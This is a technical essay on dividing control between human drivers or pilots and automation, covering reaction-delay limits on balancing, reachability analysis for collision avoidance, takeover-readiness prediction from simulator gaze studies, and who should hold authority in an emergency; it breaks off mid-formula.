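The limit on human vigilance is probably real and hard to train away, but it is dangerous only in a design that depends on vigilance. Victor and colleagues conclude that a car should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver must lead. Conflicting plans are more clearly a design problem, since software can commit to one side of an obstacle instead of averaging the two.

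## What limits follow from delay and the physics of motion?

Even an alert person who knows what to do acts on slightly old information, because eyes, brain and muscles take a few tenths of a second to turn a sight into a movement. For some systems, this delay alone rules out unaided human control, however skilled the person. A short calculation then gives the minimum a machine must contribute.

### Why a late correction can make things worse

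Suppose someone balances a one-metre stick upright on an open palm. The further the stick leans, the harder gravity pulls it over, so a small lean doubles about every 0.18 seconds. If the person takes 0.25 seconds to respond, a lean of 1 degree grows to about 2.6 degrees before the hand moves, and a correction sized for 1 degree is then too weak.

Moving the hand more forcefully swings the stick back past vertical, but for the next quarter of a second the hand is still responding to the old lean and keeps pushing the same way. The stick then falls to the other side faster than before, the next correction is even larger, and the swings grow until the stick drops.

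Stepan (2009), in *Delay effects in the human sensory system during balancing*, shows that these swings have a frequency of at most 1/(4 × delay), or one per second for a delay of 0.25 seconds. Tipsy people sway at about that rate when they walk.

### The limit on the delay

Let x be the lean and x″ its acceleration. For small leans, an uncontrolled stick follows

x″ = a x

Here a measures how unstable the system is, not how hard a car brakes. The person responds to the lean and to its speed x′, both as they were τ seconds ago:

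x″(t) = a x(t) − p x(t − τ) − d x′(t − τ)

The person can choose p and d, the strengths of the two corrections, but not τ. Stepan's derivation finds out when any choice works:

1. Try a solution of the form e^(λt). This gives λ² − a + (p + dλ)e^(−λτ) = 0, and the stick stays up only if every λ that solves it has a negative real part.
2. At one edge of stability, the stick swings steadily at some frequency ω. Putting λ = iω into the equation gives p = (a + ω²) cos(ωτ) and d = (a + ω²) sin(ωτ)/ω.
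3. The other edge is p = a. A weaker correction can't even hold a steady lean against gravity, so p has to be larger than a.
4. For slow swings, the first edge is close to p = a + (1 − aτ²/2)ω². It rises above a only if the bracket is positive. Otherwise there is no room between the two edges, and no choice of p and d works.

The condition for balancing is therefore:

aτ² < 2

The person also needs both corrections. Someone who responded to the lean but not to its speed would drop the stick at any delay.

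Stepan's method for finding the longest delay at which an object can still be balanced upright is to hang it upside down, time one full swing back and forth, and divide that time by π√2. A one-metre stick hanging from its end takes 1.64 seconds, so its limit is 0.37 seconds.

For a uniform stick whose lower end follows the hand, a = 3g/(2L), where L is the length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The shortest stick that a person can balance is ¾gτ², where τ is the delay, or 46 centimetres for a delay of 0.25 seconds. If the hand sets a force instead of a movement, as in Stepan's version, the shortest stick is four times as long.

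### What people manage in practice

Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, tested the formula on 27 people who balanced a stick on a screen by moving a computer mouse. The equipment took 122 milliseconds to respond, and the experimenters added up to 300 more. To measure each person's own delay, they made the stick vanish for half a second and timed the first correction after it came back. This delay averaged 270 milliseconds, compared with 227 for pressing a button when a light flashed.

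The shortest stick that people could balance grew roughly with the square of the total delay, as the formula predicts. But everyone needed a stick longer than the theoretical minimum, because people misjudge the lean and its speed and don't move the hand exactly as they intend. Based on the errors that Kovacs and colleagues estimated, a typical participant needed a stick nearly three times the minimum length. That puts the practical limit on aτ² at about 0.7, compared with the theoretical limit of 2. The participants were beginners on their first day, and practice would presumably bring them closer to the theoretical limit.

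Standing is also a balancing task. In *Learning to stand with unexpected sensorimotor delays*, people stood in a robotic simulator that delayed the effect of their ankle movements on their sway. They had difficulty staying upright once the simulator added 200 milliseconds to the natural delay of about 100 to 160 milliseconds.

### How much the machine has to supply

A person who is too slow to balance something alone may still manage if a machine does part of the work without delay. As an illustration, suppose the machine pushes back at once with a strength m for each unit of lean:

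x″(t) = (a − m) x(t) − p x(t − τ) − d x′(t − τ)

This is the earlier equation with a − m in place of a. The person can therefore stabilize the rest only if (a − m)τ² < 2, which means:

m > a − 2/τ²

For a = 100 per second squared, which corresponds to a stick about 15 centimetres long, a person without help would need a delay below 0.14 seconds. The table gives the machine's minimum for three longer delays. Its last column uses the practical limit of 0.7.

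| Human delay | Most the human can stabilize | Minimum m in theory | Minimum m with the practical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 s | 89 | 11 | 69 |
| 0.25 s | 32 | 68 | 89 |
| 0.5 s | 8 | 92 | 97 |

Because a is 100, these numbers are also percentages of the push needed to cancel the instability. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, the human share h can be at most 0.32, and this calculated limit sets the end of the human's bar. With a delay of 0.15 seconds, the bar would extend to 0.89.

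Human ankles work in a similar way. When a standing person starts to tip, the springiness of the tendons and feet pushes back before any nerve signal arrives. *Response to perturbation during quiet standing resembles delayed state feedback* (Zelei, Milton and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that this springiness supplies 44% to 91% of what the body needs to stay upright, and the muscles add the rest after a delay. By the formula, the springiness makes the longest tolerable delay 1.3 to 3.3 times as long. According to *Anticipatory coadaptation of ankle stiffness and sensorimotor gain for standing balance*, stiffer ankles help because they slow the fall while the muscles are still responding.

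The calculation assumes small deviations, a constant delay, unlimited force, a machine that responds instantly and without error, and a person who responds only to position and speed. Zhang, Stepan and Insperger (2018) report that responding to acceleration as well lengthens the tolerable delay by about 40%, which would lower the machine's minimum from 68 to about 37 for a delay of 0.25 seconds. Someone who could predict the motion accurately might do even better. *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track* (Nagy, Milton and Insperger, 2023) compares models of both strategies with the movements of practised and unpractised balancers. The limit therefore applies to people who respond only to position and speed, not to people in general.

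### Aircraft that need a computer to stay in the air

The X-29, an experimental American jet with forward-swept wings, made 374 test flights between 1984 and 1992. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) describes it as the most unstable fighter-like aircraft ever tested. Its designers accepted the instability because the layout reduced drag.

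*A Design Procedure for the Handling Qualities Optimization of the X-29A Aircraft* (Bosworth and Cox, 1989) reports that a small pitching movement doubled in about 150 milliseconds in the aircraft's worst flight condition. If the nose behaved like a falling stick, *a* would be about 21, and the longest tolerable delay would be 0.31 seconds in theory, or about 0.18 seconds with the practical limit. The comparison is inexact, but a pilot with a delay of 0.25 seconds would have almost no room for error even in theory.

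According to a NASA fact sheet (2021), the flight computers adjusted the control surfaces up to 40 times a second. An uncorrected deviation grew by about 12% between two commands and would have more than tripled in a quarter of a second. The pilot still decided where to fly, but the computers alone stabilized the pitch.

Under this arrangement, the pilot cannot stabilize the aircraft if the computers fail. The X-29 therefore had three digital computers, each with an analogue backup. Bosworth and Cox report that the system was designed to keep working after one sensor failure and to remain safe after a second.

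Delay limits machines too. Grauer's figures for the X-29 flying at Mach 0.9 and 8,000 feet imply that an extra 43 milliseconds of delay in the computers' control loop, less than the time between three successive commands, would have made the aircraft unstable. Grauer quotes the control engineer Gunter Stein, who called the X-29 "almost too unstable to be reasonably controlled against military specs". Design teams argued for years about what the others were doing wrong, though a short calculation would have shown that nobody could comfortably meet the original requirements.

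### Driving a car from somewhere else

Engineers often propose remote driving as a fallback for automated cars that reach their limits. A person in a control room watches video from the car and sends back steering and speed commands. The operator's reaction time is the same as it would be in the car, but the equipment adds further delay.

*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) measured the delay from camera to screen by flashing a light in front of the camera and detecting it on the operator's monitor. Most results were between 150 and 160 milliseconds. The network added only 2 to 3 milliseconds with a short-range vehicle radio and 18 to 20 with 5G. An earlier trial, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), found an average camera-to-screen delay of 202 milliseconds.

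In the 2026 trial, most of the delay came from capturing, compressing and displaying the video, so a faster network would hardly have shortened it. A network can still cause trouble when its delay varies. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) cites large-scale measurements in which this variation, especially while the vehicle is moving, was a key obstacle to reliable remote driving. Camera-to-screen figures leave out the time commands take to reach the car and move its wheels.

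The two trials' conclusions differ more than their measurements. The 2026 trial describes its delay as optimal for remote driving, while the 2025 trial describes its own as safe only below 20 km/h. At 30 km/h, a car travels 1.7 metres in 202 milliseconds. Neither conclusion is based on a count of crashes or near misses, so the 20 km/h limit is a cautious judgement rather than a measured threshold.

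Another 0.2 seconds is a modest addition to a 1.5-second reaction time in an emergency stop, but it matters more for continuous steering. On a dry road, an ordinary car doesn't fall away from its path as a stick does, so a is roughly zero and the condition aτ² < 2 always holds. Delay instead limits how strongly the operator can correct an error. With a = 0, the equations for the edge of stability give a largest workable p of about 0.55/τ².

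A driver in the car, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, could respond to each metre of sideways error with up to 8.8 m/s² of sideways acceleration. For a remote operator with a delay of 0.45 seconds, the maximum is 2.7 m/s², less than a third as much. The remote operator has to steer more gently, which uses more road, and so must drive more slowly. If the rear of the car slides out, the car can become unstable, and the stricter limit then applies as well.

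### From which states is a crash unavoidable?

Balancing requires endless corrections. A simpler question is whether a driver heading for an obstacle can still avoid it with any action available now. Reachability analysis answers this for every possible state of the car at once. The state, written z, lists everything that matters for the motion, such as position, direction and speed.

The Hamilton–Jacobi method starts with a function c(z) that is negative when the car is clear of the obstacle and zero or positive when it has hit it. Each possible series of actions has a worst moment, when c is highest. The value V(z) is the result of choosing the actions that make this worst moment as harmless as possible:

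V(z) = minimum over all actions of [maximum over time of c]

If V is negative, at least one series of actions avoids the crash. If it is zero or positive, none does. A computer can't try every series of actions, so it works backwards one short step at a time:

V(z) = the larger of c(z) and the lowest V that any action can reach in the next step

In words, a state is unsafe if the car has already crashed or if every available action leads to another unsafe state. The computer starts with the crash states and repeats the step, and the unsafe set grows until nothing changes. As the steps become infinitely short, the rule turns into the Hamilton–Jacobi equation:

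max{ c − V, ∂V/∂t + min over u of ∇V · f(z, u) } = 0

Here u is the action and f(z, u) is how fast the state changes under it.

A driver's delay enlarges the unsafe set because the car continues as before until the driver's action takes effect. A state is therefore unsafe for the driver if the car will enter the original unsafe set before then. For straight-line braking, this reproduces the stopping distances calculated earlier. At 100 km/h, the unsafe set begins 48 metres from the obstacle if braking is immediate and 90 metres from it if the driver's delay is 1.5 seconds.

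The effect is much stronger in an unstable system. If the hand under the 15-centimetre stick can push with only limited force, some leans are too large to recover from even without delay. Each tenth of a second of delay divides the largest recoverable lean by 2.7, so a delay of 0.25 seconds reduces it to 8% of its value without delay, and a delay of 0.5 seconds reduces it to less than 1%.

### Using the unsafe set to time an intervention

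*Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; also listed as *Safety-Critical Human-Machine Shared Driving*) applies this idea to shared steering. The aim is to leave the driver mostly alone until the car gets close to the unsafe set. The earlier rule that sets the machine's share of control from scores for insight and ability comes from the same paper.

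Zhao and colleagues describe their car's state with six numbers: two for position, two for speed, one for the direction it faces and one for how fast it is turning. A complete table of V with 50 values for each number would have more than 15 billion entries, so they trained neural networks to estimate V from data instead. Four drivers made over 300 attempts to avoid obstacles, and the researchers expanded the recordings of these attempts into 31 million samples.

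The two scores come from this estimate. For insight, the software compares the value of the driver's current action with the best value available. If the best action would give −10 and the driver's gives −4, the insight is 0.4. The ability score depends only on V, so a drunk driver and a sober one get the same score if their cars are in the same state.

A second program learned to steer over 6,000 simulated runs using reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error to earn a higher reward. The reward was lower when the car came near the unsafe set or when the machine steered jerkily or differently from the driver. The researchers compared this program with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a version that used a map of risk around the obstacle.

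| Method | Avoided crash, insight 0.3 | Steering disagreement, insight 0.3 | Avoided crash, insight 0.7 | Steering disagreement, insight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 71.8% | 100% | 24.1% |
| Risk map | 89.2% | 74.9% | 100% | 26.3% |
| Reachability | 93.4% | 74.6% | 100% | 17.9% |

All three methods prevented every crash when the driver was responding well, and the reachability method interfered least. When the driver was poor, the reachability method prevented more crashes than the other two, though not through less disagreement with the driver.

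The researchers then tested a real electric car with steer-by-wire on a closed road at 45 km/h. The system detected an obstacle only when its edge was 15 metres away, or 1.2 seconds at that speed. With the reachability method, the car avoided the obstacle and travelled 4.5 metres further in six seconds than with the risk-map method, because it swerved less. In a harder test with two drivers, the system intervened when a crash was almost unavoidable. The car had no collisions with the reachability method and one slight scrape with the risk-map method.

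The software had 10 milliseconds for each calculation. It took 4.91 milliseconds on average and 8.79 at most, so it was fast enough for the car, with little time to spare in the slowest case. The heavy computation needed to learn the unsafe set was done beforehand.

The study shows that the method can run in a real car, but one scrape is not enough evidence to rank the two methods on the road. In the comparison, the risk-map method also received driver inputs from a lookup table rather than a live driver. In simulation, when the driver's delay reached 0.75 seconds, the car abandoned its original route and braked hard. This fits the theory, since a longer delay leaves fewer ways to avoid a collision.

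### A guarantee or a quiet journey

In simulations with poor drivers, 6.6% of the runs failed, although Zhao and colleagues write that their constraints guaranteed safety. An exact solution of the Hamilton–Jacobi equation would guarantee safety if the model of the car and the road was right. Zhao and colleagues instead used an estimate learned from four drivers' data, and they used penalties to train the program to follow it.

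A real guarantee also has a drawback, because the calculation has to assume the worst possible action by every other road user, as in Hajnorouzi and colleagues' driving game. On a two-lane road, an oncoming car can swerve 2 metres sideways in 0.82 seconds, so a driver who needs a second to respond can't avoid it. By that standard, every oncoming car briefly puts the driver in the unsafe set, and a machine that followed the calculation strictly would intervene each time.

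Needless intervention is a problem even when no other road user is moving. Suppose a driver approaching a stationary queue at 50 km/h intends to brake comfortably at 3 m/s², starting 32 metres away. A machine that intervened at 33 metres, the stopping distance given earlier for a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, would brake just before this attentive driver was going to.

The machine could wait until its own limit of 16 metres to brake, but that leaves no margin for error. If the road is wetter than the software estimated and allows a deceleration of only 5 m/s², the car hits the queue at 31 km/h.

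The insight score is a sensible way to choose a point in between. A driver who is already braking or steering well needs less help at the same distance than one who is doing nothing, so the machine can keep a generous margin without overriding both drivers. The score can't detect that a driver has seen the queue until the driver brakes or steers. Predicting the response earlier would take other evidence, such as where the driver is looking.

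## Can a vehicle predict which divisions of control will remain workable?

To hand over control in good time, a car has to predict how long its automation can keep driving and how soon the driver could take over. Cars can already forecast some of their own limits, such as the end of a motorway. Predicting whether a particular driver will take over safely is much harder, and most of the evidence comes from small simulator studies.

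In *Human System Integration at System Limits and System Failure*, Flemisch, Schwalm and colleagues (2019) named the confidence horizon, a way of combining the two predictions, as a next step for their research. They hoped it would help drivers and cars cross the "dangerous valleys" of automation.

### Up to here, and from here

Herzberger, Usai and Flemisch (2022), in *Confidence Horizon for a Dynamic Balance Between Drivers and Vehicle Automation*, mark the farthest point on the road ahead that the automation can drive to and the earliest point at which the human can take over. If the human's point comes first, the two abilities overlap and there is room for a handover. If the automation's point comes first, the gap between them is a control deficit that the car can predict.

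Suppose a car is driving itself at 100 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway when it detects a broken-down vehicle 350 metres ahead. It can't change lanes by itself, so its automation can carry on only until it has to start braking. Stopping at 4 m/s² takes 96 metres, so the car must start braking within 254 metres, or 9.1 seconds. The driver is reading, and the car predicts that they will need 6 seconds to understand the scene and take the controls. The car covers 167 metres in that time, which leaves 87 metres, or 3.1 seconds, when the driver is able to take over and the automation can still carry on.

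If the car detects the vehicle only 200 metres ahead, the automation has to start braking after 104 metres, but the driver will not be ready to take over until the car has travelled 167. That leaves 33 metres, and even hard braking on a dry road takes 48 metres to stop the car.

| | 350 m away, 100 km/h | 200 m away, 100 km/h | 200 m away, 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation can drive up to | 254 m (9.1 s) | 104 m (3.7 s) | 138 m (6.2 s) |
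| Driver could take over from | 167 m (6.0 s) | 167 m (6.0 s) | 133 m (6.0 s) |
| Result | Overlap of 87 m (3.1 s) | Gap of 63 m (2.3 s) | Overlap of 5 m (0.2 s) |

The last column shows that a slower car might have avoided the gap, though with almost no margin.

These figures hold only if both predictions are exact. If half of drivers in this state are ready within 6 seconds but one in twenty needs more than 10, the car must put the driver's point at 278 metres for a 95% chance that the driver is ready in time, which turns the 87-metre overlap into a 24-metre gap. A confidence horizon therefore needs a stated standard of success, as do the bars for human and machine ability.

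The answer also depends on how much control the driver is taking back. In an example from Herzberger and colleagues, the driver could safely move from highly automated to partially automated driving, but not directly to manual driving. The horizon is the same feasible range, worked out for places the car has not reached yet. Engineers could calculate the automation's limit with reachability analysis, but they have no equation for the driver's limit.

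### Request, warn again or stop

The car uses the horizon to choose between a takeover request and a minimum-risk manoeuvre. Herzberger and colleagues set out a procedure with two warnings. In a later version from the same group at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, the car gives the second warning only if the driver seems unready. That version works roughly like this:

1. The car detects a limit ahead and checks whether there is enough time for a handover.
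2. If there isn't, it starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre.
3. If there is, it requests a takeover and watches how the driver responds.
4. If the driver looks ready and acts, the car hands over control.
5. If the driver seems unready and there is still time, the car warns again.
6. If the driver still doesn't respond adequately, the car starts the minimum-risk manoeuvre while it has room to complete it.

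In the 2022 design, the car also tells the driver that it has barred a takeover during the manoeuvre.

A car can stop more gently if it determines early that the driver won't be ready. In the 350-metre example, a car that waits until the last moment has to brake at 4 m/s². If it determines this after 2 seconds, it still has 294 metres and can stop by braking at 1.3 m/s². It could also use some of the saved time to warn the driver again.

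UN Regulation 157 limits this benefit because it normally requires a Level 3 car to wait at least 10 seconds for the driver to take over, so a car that stopped waiting after 2 seconds would usually break the rule.

### Judging readiness from the first glances

The Aachen researchers wanted to predict from a driver's behaviour during automated driving whether the driver could take over, but they knew of no valid set of criteria for this. They proposed a less ambitious method, the diagnostic takeover request, in which the car issues the request and then monitors where the driver looks. If drivers who are about to fail look around differently from those about to succeed, the car can detect a bad takeover before the driver touches the controls.

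The researchers first tested this idea with 50 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself at 130 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway, and participants could take their hands off the wheel. Half of them could also play Tetris on a tablet in the centre console. Playing would be misuse of this Level 2 system on a real road, but the researchers allowed it because they wanted about half of the takeovers to fail.

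After 15 minutes, a broken-down car blocked the lane, and fast traffic filled the lane to the left. The researchers counted a takeover as safe if the driver braked in time or swerved into the clear right-hand lane. They counted it as unsafe if the driver hit the car or the guardrail, or swerved into occupied lanes. They then repeated the experiment with 38 other people in a different simulator. The table converts their percentages into numbers of people.

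| Study | Activity | Safe takeovers | Unsafe takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people | No game | 17 | 8 |
| 50 people | Tablet game | 7 | 18 |
| 38 people | No game | 14 | 3 |
| 38 people | Tablet game | 9 | 12 |

Over both studies, 74% of the people without the game took over safely, compared with 35% of those with it.

Eye trackers recorded the order in which participants looked at the road, the mirrors, the instrument panel and the tablet. The six most common patterns were as follows.

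| Where the driver looked after the request | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Tablet, instrument panel, road | 5 | 12 |
| Road, instrument panel, road | 7 | 7 |
| Road only | 9 | 1 |
| Tablet, road, instrument panel | 2 | 6 |
| Tablet, road | 2 | 5 |
| Road, left mirror, road | 7 | 0 |

The other 25 people produced 18 more patterns, and 12 of those patterns came from one person each. If that one person took over unsafely, the pattern has a failure rate of 100%, but this is almost useless for predicting how the next driver will do. Even the most common pattern's failure rate changed between studies. In the original study, 8 of the 9 people who looked from the tablet to the instrument panel and then to the road failed, but in the repeat only 4 of 8 did.

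Grouping the patterns by where they start puts more people in each group. Of the 41 people who began at the tablet, 29 had an unsafe takeover, compared with 8 of the 35 who began at the road. The researchers suggest that drivers who were already facing the road may have noticed the problem in their peripheral vision. They also question the value of showing warnings in the instrument panel, which draws the driver's eyes away from the hazard.

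A car may not need an eye tracker to get most of this information, though. Predicting failure for everyone who looked at the tablet first would catch 29 of the 41 unsafe takeovers and wrongly flag 12 of the 47 safe ones. Predicting failure for everyone who had the game would catch 30 and wrongly flag 16. In these data, knowing where drivers looked first adds little to knowing that they had the game. Longer glance patterns may contain more information, but 88 people are too few to show it.

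The researchers acknowledge that each pattern includes very few people. They fairly regard the studies as a sign that the method could work, but the data do not yet support using a classifier to decide who may drive.

### Three ways to hand over

The same group then put the diagnostic request into a complete handover and compared it with two simpler designs in a simulator. Twenty people took part, and each used only one design:

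- In the baseline, the car sounded an alert and its automation switched off at once.
- In the braking design, the car sounded the same alert but braked to a stop if the driver didn't respond.
- In the attention-sensitive design, the car judged the driver's readiness from their gaze. It could warn an unready driver again, hand over control or stop. It also projected advice onto the windscreen, such as a green arrow towards the clear lane.

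Each person faced two hazards twice: a broken-down car on a motorway and a vehicle coming from the right at a rural intersection. The table shows how many people took over successfully.

| Design | Intersection, first time | Intersection, second time | Motorway, first time | Motorway, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (6 people) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Braking (7 people) | 4 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
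| Attention-sensitive (7 people) | 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

The researchers had expected the attention-sensitive design to do best everywhere. It beat the baseline at the intersection but did worse on the motorway, where the difference came entirely from the first attempt. With groups this small, chance could explain both results. A comparison with the braking design is more informative, because that design had the same alert sound and an automatic stop but no gaze tracking. The attention-sensitive design did no better than the braking design in any column, so the experiment provides no evidence that judging the driver's readiness helped.

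The measure of success may be unfair to the two designs that could stop the car. The researchers defined success as the driver taking over and resolving the situation without a crash, so it would not count as a success if the car correctly recognized an unready driver and stopped safely. A better test would count crashes and needless stops separately.

The researchers also looked for signs that separated successful drivers from unsuccessful ones. Besides gaze, they had recorded grip on the wheel, steering, pedal use and pressure on the seat. Successful drivers typically looked at the road within 1 second of the request, gripped the wheel within 2 seconds and steered or braked sensibly within 3. This pattern fitted 87% of the successful drivers, while 95% of the unsuccessful ones missed these steps or did something dangerous.

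Those percentages overstate how well a car could predict a failure. The researchers found the patterns after the experiment, in the same data they used to measure the fit, and patterns chosen this way nearly always fit new people less well. The last step is also almost the same as the outcome, since a driver who steers sensibly within 3 seconds has more or less succeeded. With only the look and the grip, the patterns identified 82% of successful takeovers and 82% of unsuccessful ones. That figure is closer to what a car could use, but it also needs to be tested on new drivers. The researchers had not yet made the detection work while the car was driving.

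### Should drivers see the horizon?

If a car can predict how long the human and the machine can each drive, it could show the driver these limits. The 2022 design by Herzberger and colleagues projects both end points onto the driver's view of the road.

In a 2020 design study, most participants disliked this idea. The Aachen researchers showed 12 people four versions of the broken-down car scenario, combining either an overlap or a gap with either 10 or 3 seconds to a collision. Participants then sketched what they wanted to see on the windscreen. Only one would show drivers the full horizon. Five would show the automation's part under certain conditions, and six would never show any of it. People found a prediction of their own ability confusing or uncanny.

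A car may detect an obstacle perfectly well and still be unable to steer round it. Most participants also failed to fully understand this gap, and couldn't see why a car that was about to fail would still give them information. They preferred simple cues, such as a frame around the obstacle, the remaining distance and an arrow towards a clear lane. They also wanted the car to indicate when it was carrying out a minimum-risk manoeuvre.

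Twelve people are too few to settle how a display should look, but their objection makes sense. A driver with a few seconds left needs to know what to do, and a forecast of their readiness gives them one more thing to interpret. The horizon seems more useful inside the software, where it can determine when to warn the driver.

### Two kinds of error

A car that estimates whether its driver is ready to take over may wrongly hand control to an unready driver, which can cause a crash within seconds, or wrongly refuse it to a capable one. A wrong refusal usually leads to an unnecessary stop, which is less serious but still leaves a stationary car on the road. The result can be worse if the driver could have steered round an obstacle that the car can't avoid.

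The number of wrong refusals depends heavily on how many drivers are unready. Suppose a car makes 1,000 takeover requests and correctly classifies 82% of ready drivers and 82% of unready drivers.

| | 10% of drivers unready | 1% of drivers unready |
|---|---|---|
| Unready drivers judged ready | 18 | 2 |
| Capable drivers judged unready | 162 | 178 |
| Share of "unready" verdicts that are wrong | 66% | 96% |

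A large share of takeovers failed in the three simulator experiments, partly because the researchers had designed the situations to be hard. Far fewer drivers should fail on real roads, so nearly all of the classifier's "unready" predictions would be wrong there, even if it distinguished ready from unready drivers just as well.

A designer can trade one error for the other by changing how sure the car has to be. Let p be the chance that the driver is unready, C the harm from handing over to an unready driver and S the harm from an unnecessary stop. Refusing is the better choice if:

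p × C > (1 − p) × S

If a bad handover is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop, the car should refuse to hand over control whenever the probability of a bad handover, p, is above 1/21, or about 5%. The gaze data aren't precise enough to apply that threshold. Among people who looked only at the road, one in ten still failed. None of the seven who also checked the left mirror failed, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of more than 30%.

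A second warning helps because it limits the harm when the car wrongly judges a driver unready. If there is still time, the driver only gets another alert and can show readiness by acting. The same error is much more serious once the car bars a takeover, as in the 2022 design. In the 20-person test, drivers could still override the emergency braking.

### Better predictors of readiness

Other researchers are trying to improve the prediction with more sensors. Pakdamanian and colleagues reported in 2021 that their program DeepTake predicted with 96% accuracy whether drivers intended to take over, and with 93% accuracy how long they would take. It combined data on the car, the driver's body, the driver's other task and the driver's own ratings. It was only 83% accurate in predicting the quality of the takeover, which is the most important of the three predictions for the car.

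Cameras are the easiest of these sensors to put in a production car. *Driver-Net* (2025) combines several cameras to assess readiness. Bodily signals are harder to use because one signal can have several causes. Skin conductance, for example, responds similarly to stress and anger. The AAA Foundation's *Measuring and predicting drivers takeover readiness and supporting takeover transitions* describes a 32-person study of behavioural and physiological signs of a successful takeover. The study also tested a system that guides the driver's eyes towards possible danger during the takeover. If such guidance works, the car can improve the driver's readiness as well as measure it.

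Readiness also depends on what the driver has to deal with. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, had people take over driving in a simulator when they met either a pedestrian or a crash blocking the road. Participants had no other task, held a conversation or did a memory task, while the researchers recorded their heart activity, skin conductance and activity at the front of the brain. The type of hazard affected the takeover more than the other task did. Drivers made longer and more variable manoeuvres for pedestrians, and responded faster and more steadily to the crash.

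This is a problem for any system that monitors only the driver. The same person in the same state may be ready for a stationary car but not for a pedestrian who could walk either way. A useful prediction must combine the driver's state with the situation, as the feasible range does. The finding doesn't mean that distraction is harmless, because conversation and memory tasks leave the eyes free, unlike a tablet game.

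Drivers' own judgement helps to some extent in predicting how quickly they can take over. Azimi and colleagues cite research by Liang and colleagues in which drivers who felt they had less spare capacity took longer to do so. Such predictions could feed into the adaptive time budgets studied in Liang's thesis, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2026). But a car can't simply ask drivers whether they are ready, because people may judge themselves ready when they aren't, as Saito and colleagues (2018), among others, found.

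### What has been tested on roads

Engineers have made more progress in predicting when the automation will be able to drive than when the driver will. *Towards self-aware vehicle automation for improved usability and safer automation mediation* (De Campos, Knauss and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built into a Volvo XC90 that predicts when the car's Level 2 driver assistance will become available or unavailable. The work was part of Mediator, a European project on deciding whether the driver or the automation is fitter to drive.

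The software divides the route into short segments and gives each a score:

score = 5 × (the coefficients of all the road conditions multiplied together)

A perfect condition has a coefficient of 1, and one that rules out automation has a coefficient of 0. With the standard threshold of 3.76, a missing right-hand lane marking (0.98) leaves a score of 4.9, so the automation is available. Roadworks (0.75) lower the score to 3.75, just under the threshold, and a missing centre marking lowers it to 0. The software then converts the distance to the next change into a time, which the car shows on a screen and as a shrinking bar of light.

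Seven test drivers drove the car for 70 hours on Swedish public roads. The software's first prediction of the time to a change was usually within 20 seconds of the true value, although some errors approached a minute. A car at 100 km/h travels 556 metres in 20 seconds, and researchers typically recommend allowing less than half that time for a takeover. The car kept updating its forecast, which was more accurate for shorter stretches, so the initial error mattered less than these figures suggest.

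The predictions of where automation would be available were also good. The software correctly identified 97.5% of the road where automation was unavailable and wrongly predicted that it would be available on the other 2.5%. De Campos and colleagues caution that they had repeatedly corrected the route data, which may have improved these results, and that they weren't trying to show how well the system works elsewhere.

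The car gave its first notice 30 seconds before the predicted end of automation, and drivers typically switched the automation off with 20 to 25 seconds left. This margin is far more comfortable than in the emergencies in the simulator studies. However, the drivers all worked for companies involved in the project and were used to prototypes. The forecasts also relied on stored information about the route, which can be used to predict a roundabout but not a car that has just broken down.

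Evidence about the driver is harder to collect on roads. Wang and Zhou (2026) note in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* that road and test-track studies of takeover requests are small and scripted. They collected a much larger set of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars, but these drivers often took over without a request.

In 2,031 of these takeovers, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou found that in 78.5% of them, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch. Some of this decline would have happened anyway, because drivers tend to step in when a situation is getting worse. Even so, the car should keep checking for danger after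 the switch, and the human's point on the horizon should be set at the time when the driver's response has taken effect.

These recordings can't test the diagnostic takeover request, because their only video shows the road ahead, not the driver. A suitable collection would need to be large and also record the driver's eyes. If 1% of takeovers on real roads were unsafe, researchers would need to record about 4,100 takeovers to observe as many failures as the two gaze studies did with 88 people.

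## Who should have authority when only one side can act in time?

A car that can predict whether the driver or the automation will be able to act still needs a rule for which one is allowed to. Under the traditional rule, which aviation did much to shape, the automation may assist and warn, but the human must have final authority.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that a machine must sometimes take authority without asking. If the driver is too late to brake but the machine still has time, a machine that waits for permission lets the car crash.

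### What the principle assumes

One argument for human authority is that people hold the driver responsible for safety, and it would be unfair to do so without putting the driver in command. Another is that the driver is a safeguard against the machine's mistakes, since sensors and software can misread a situation.

Both are good reasons to let a human overrule a machine, but only if the human can do so in time. A driver who is 0.9 seconds from a loose tyre can't use final authority, because the car will hit the tyre before they decide what to do.

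A defender of the principle could reply that automatic braking doesn't take authority away from people, because the car follows rules that engineers and regulators set in advance, and the driver chose to drive a car with automatic braking. The reply is reasonable, but it moves authority from the driver in the emergency to other people who made their decisions months or years earlier. Inagaki and Sheridan are asking who should have authority during the emergency.

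They also accept that the answer would be almost obvious if the machine never made mistakes, so their model allows the machine to misjudge both the traffic and the driver.

### A warning or the brakes

Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes hard and the driver hasn't reacted. The machine has to detect the danger and also detect that the driver isn't braking. It can then either warn the driver or brake by itself. The chances of preventing the crash are:

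warning = P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected) × P(driver responds)

automatic braking = P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected)

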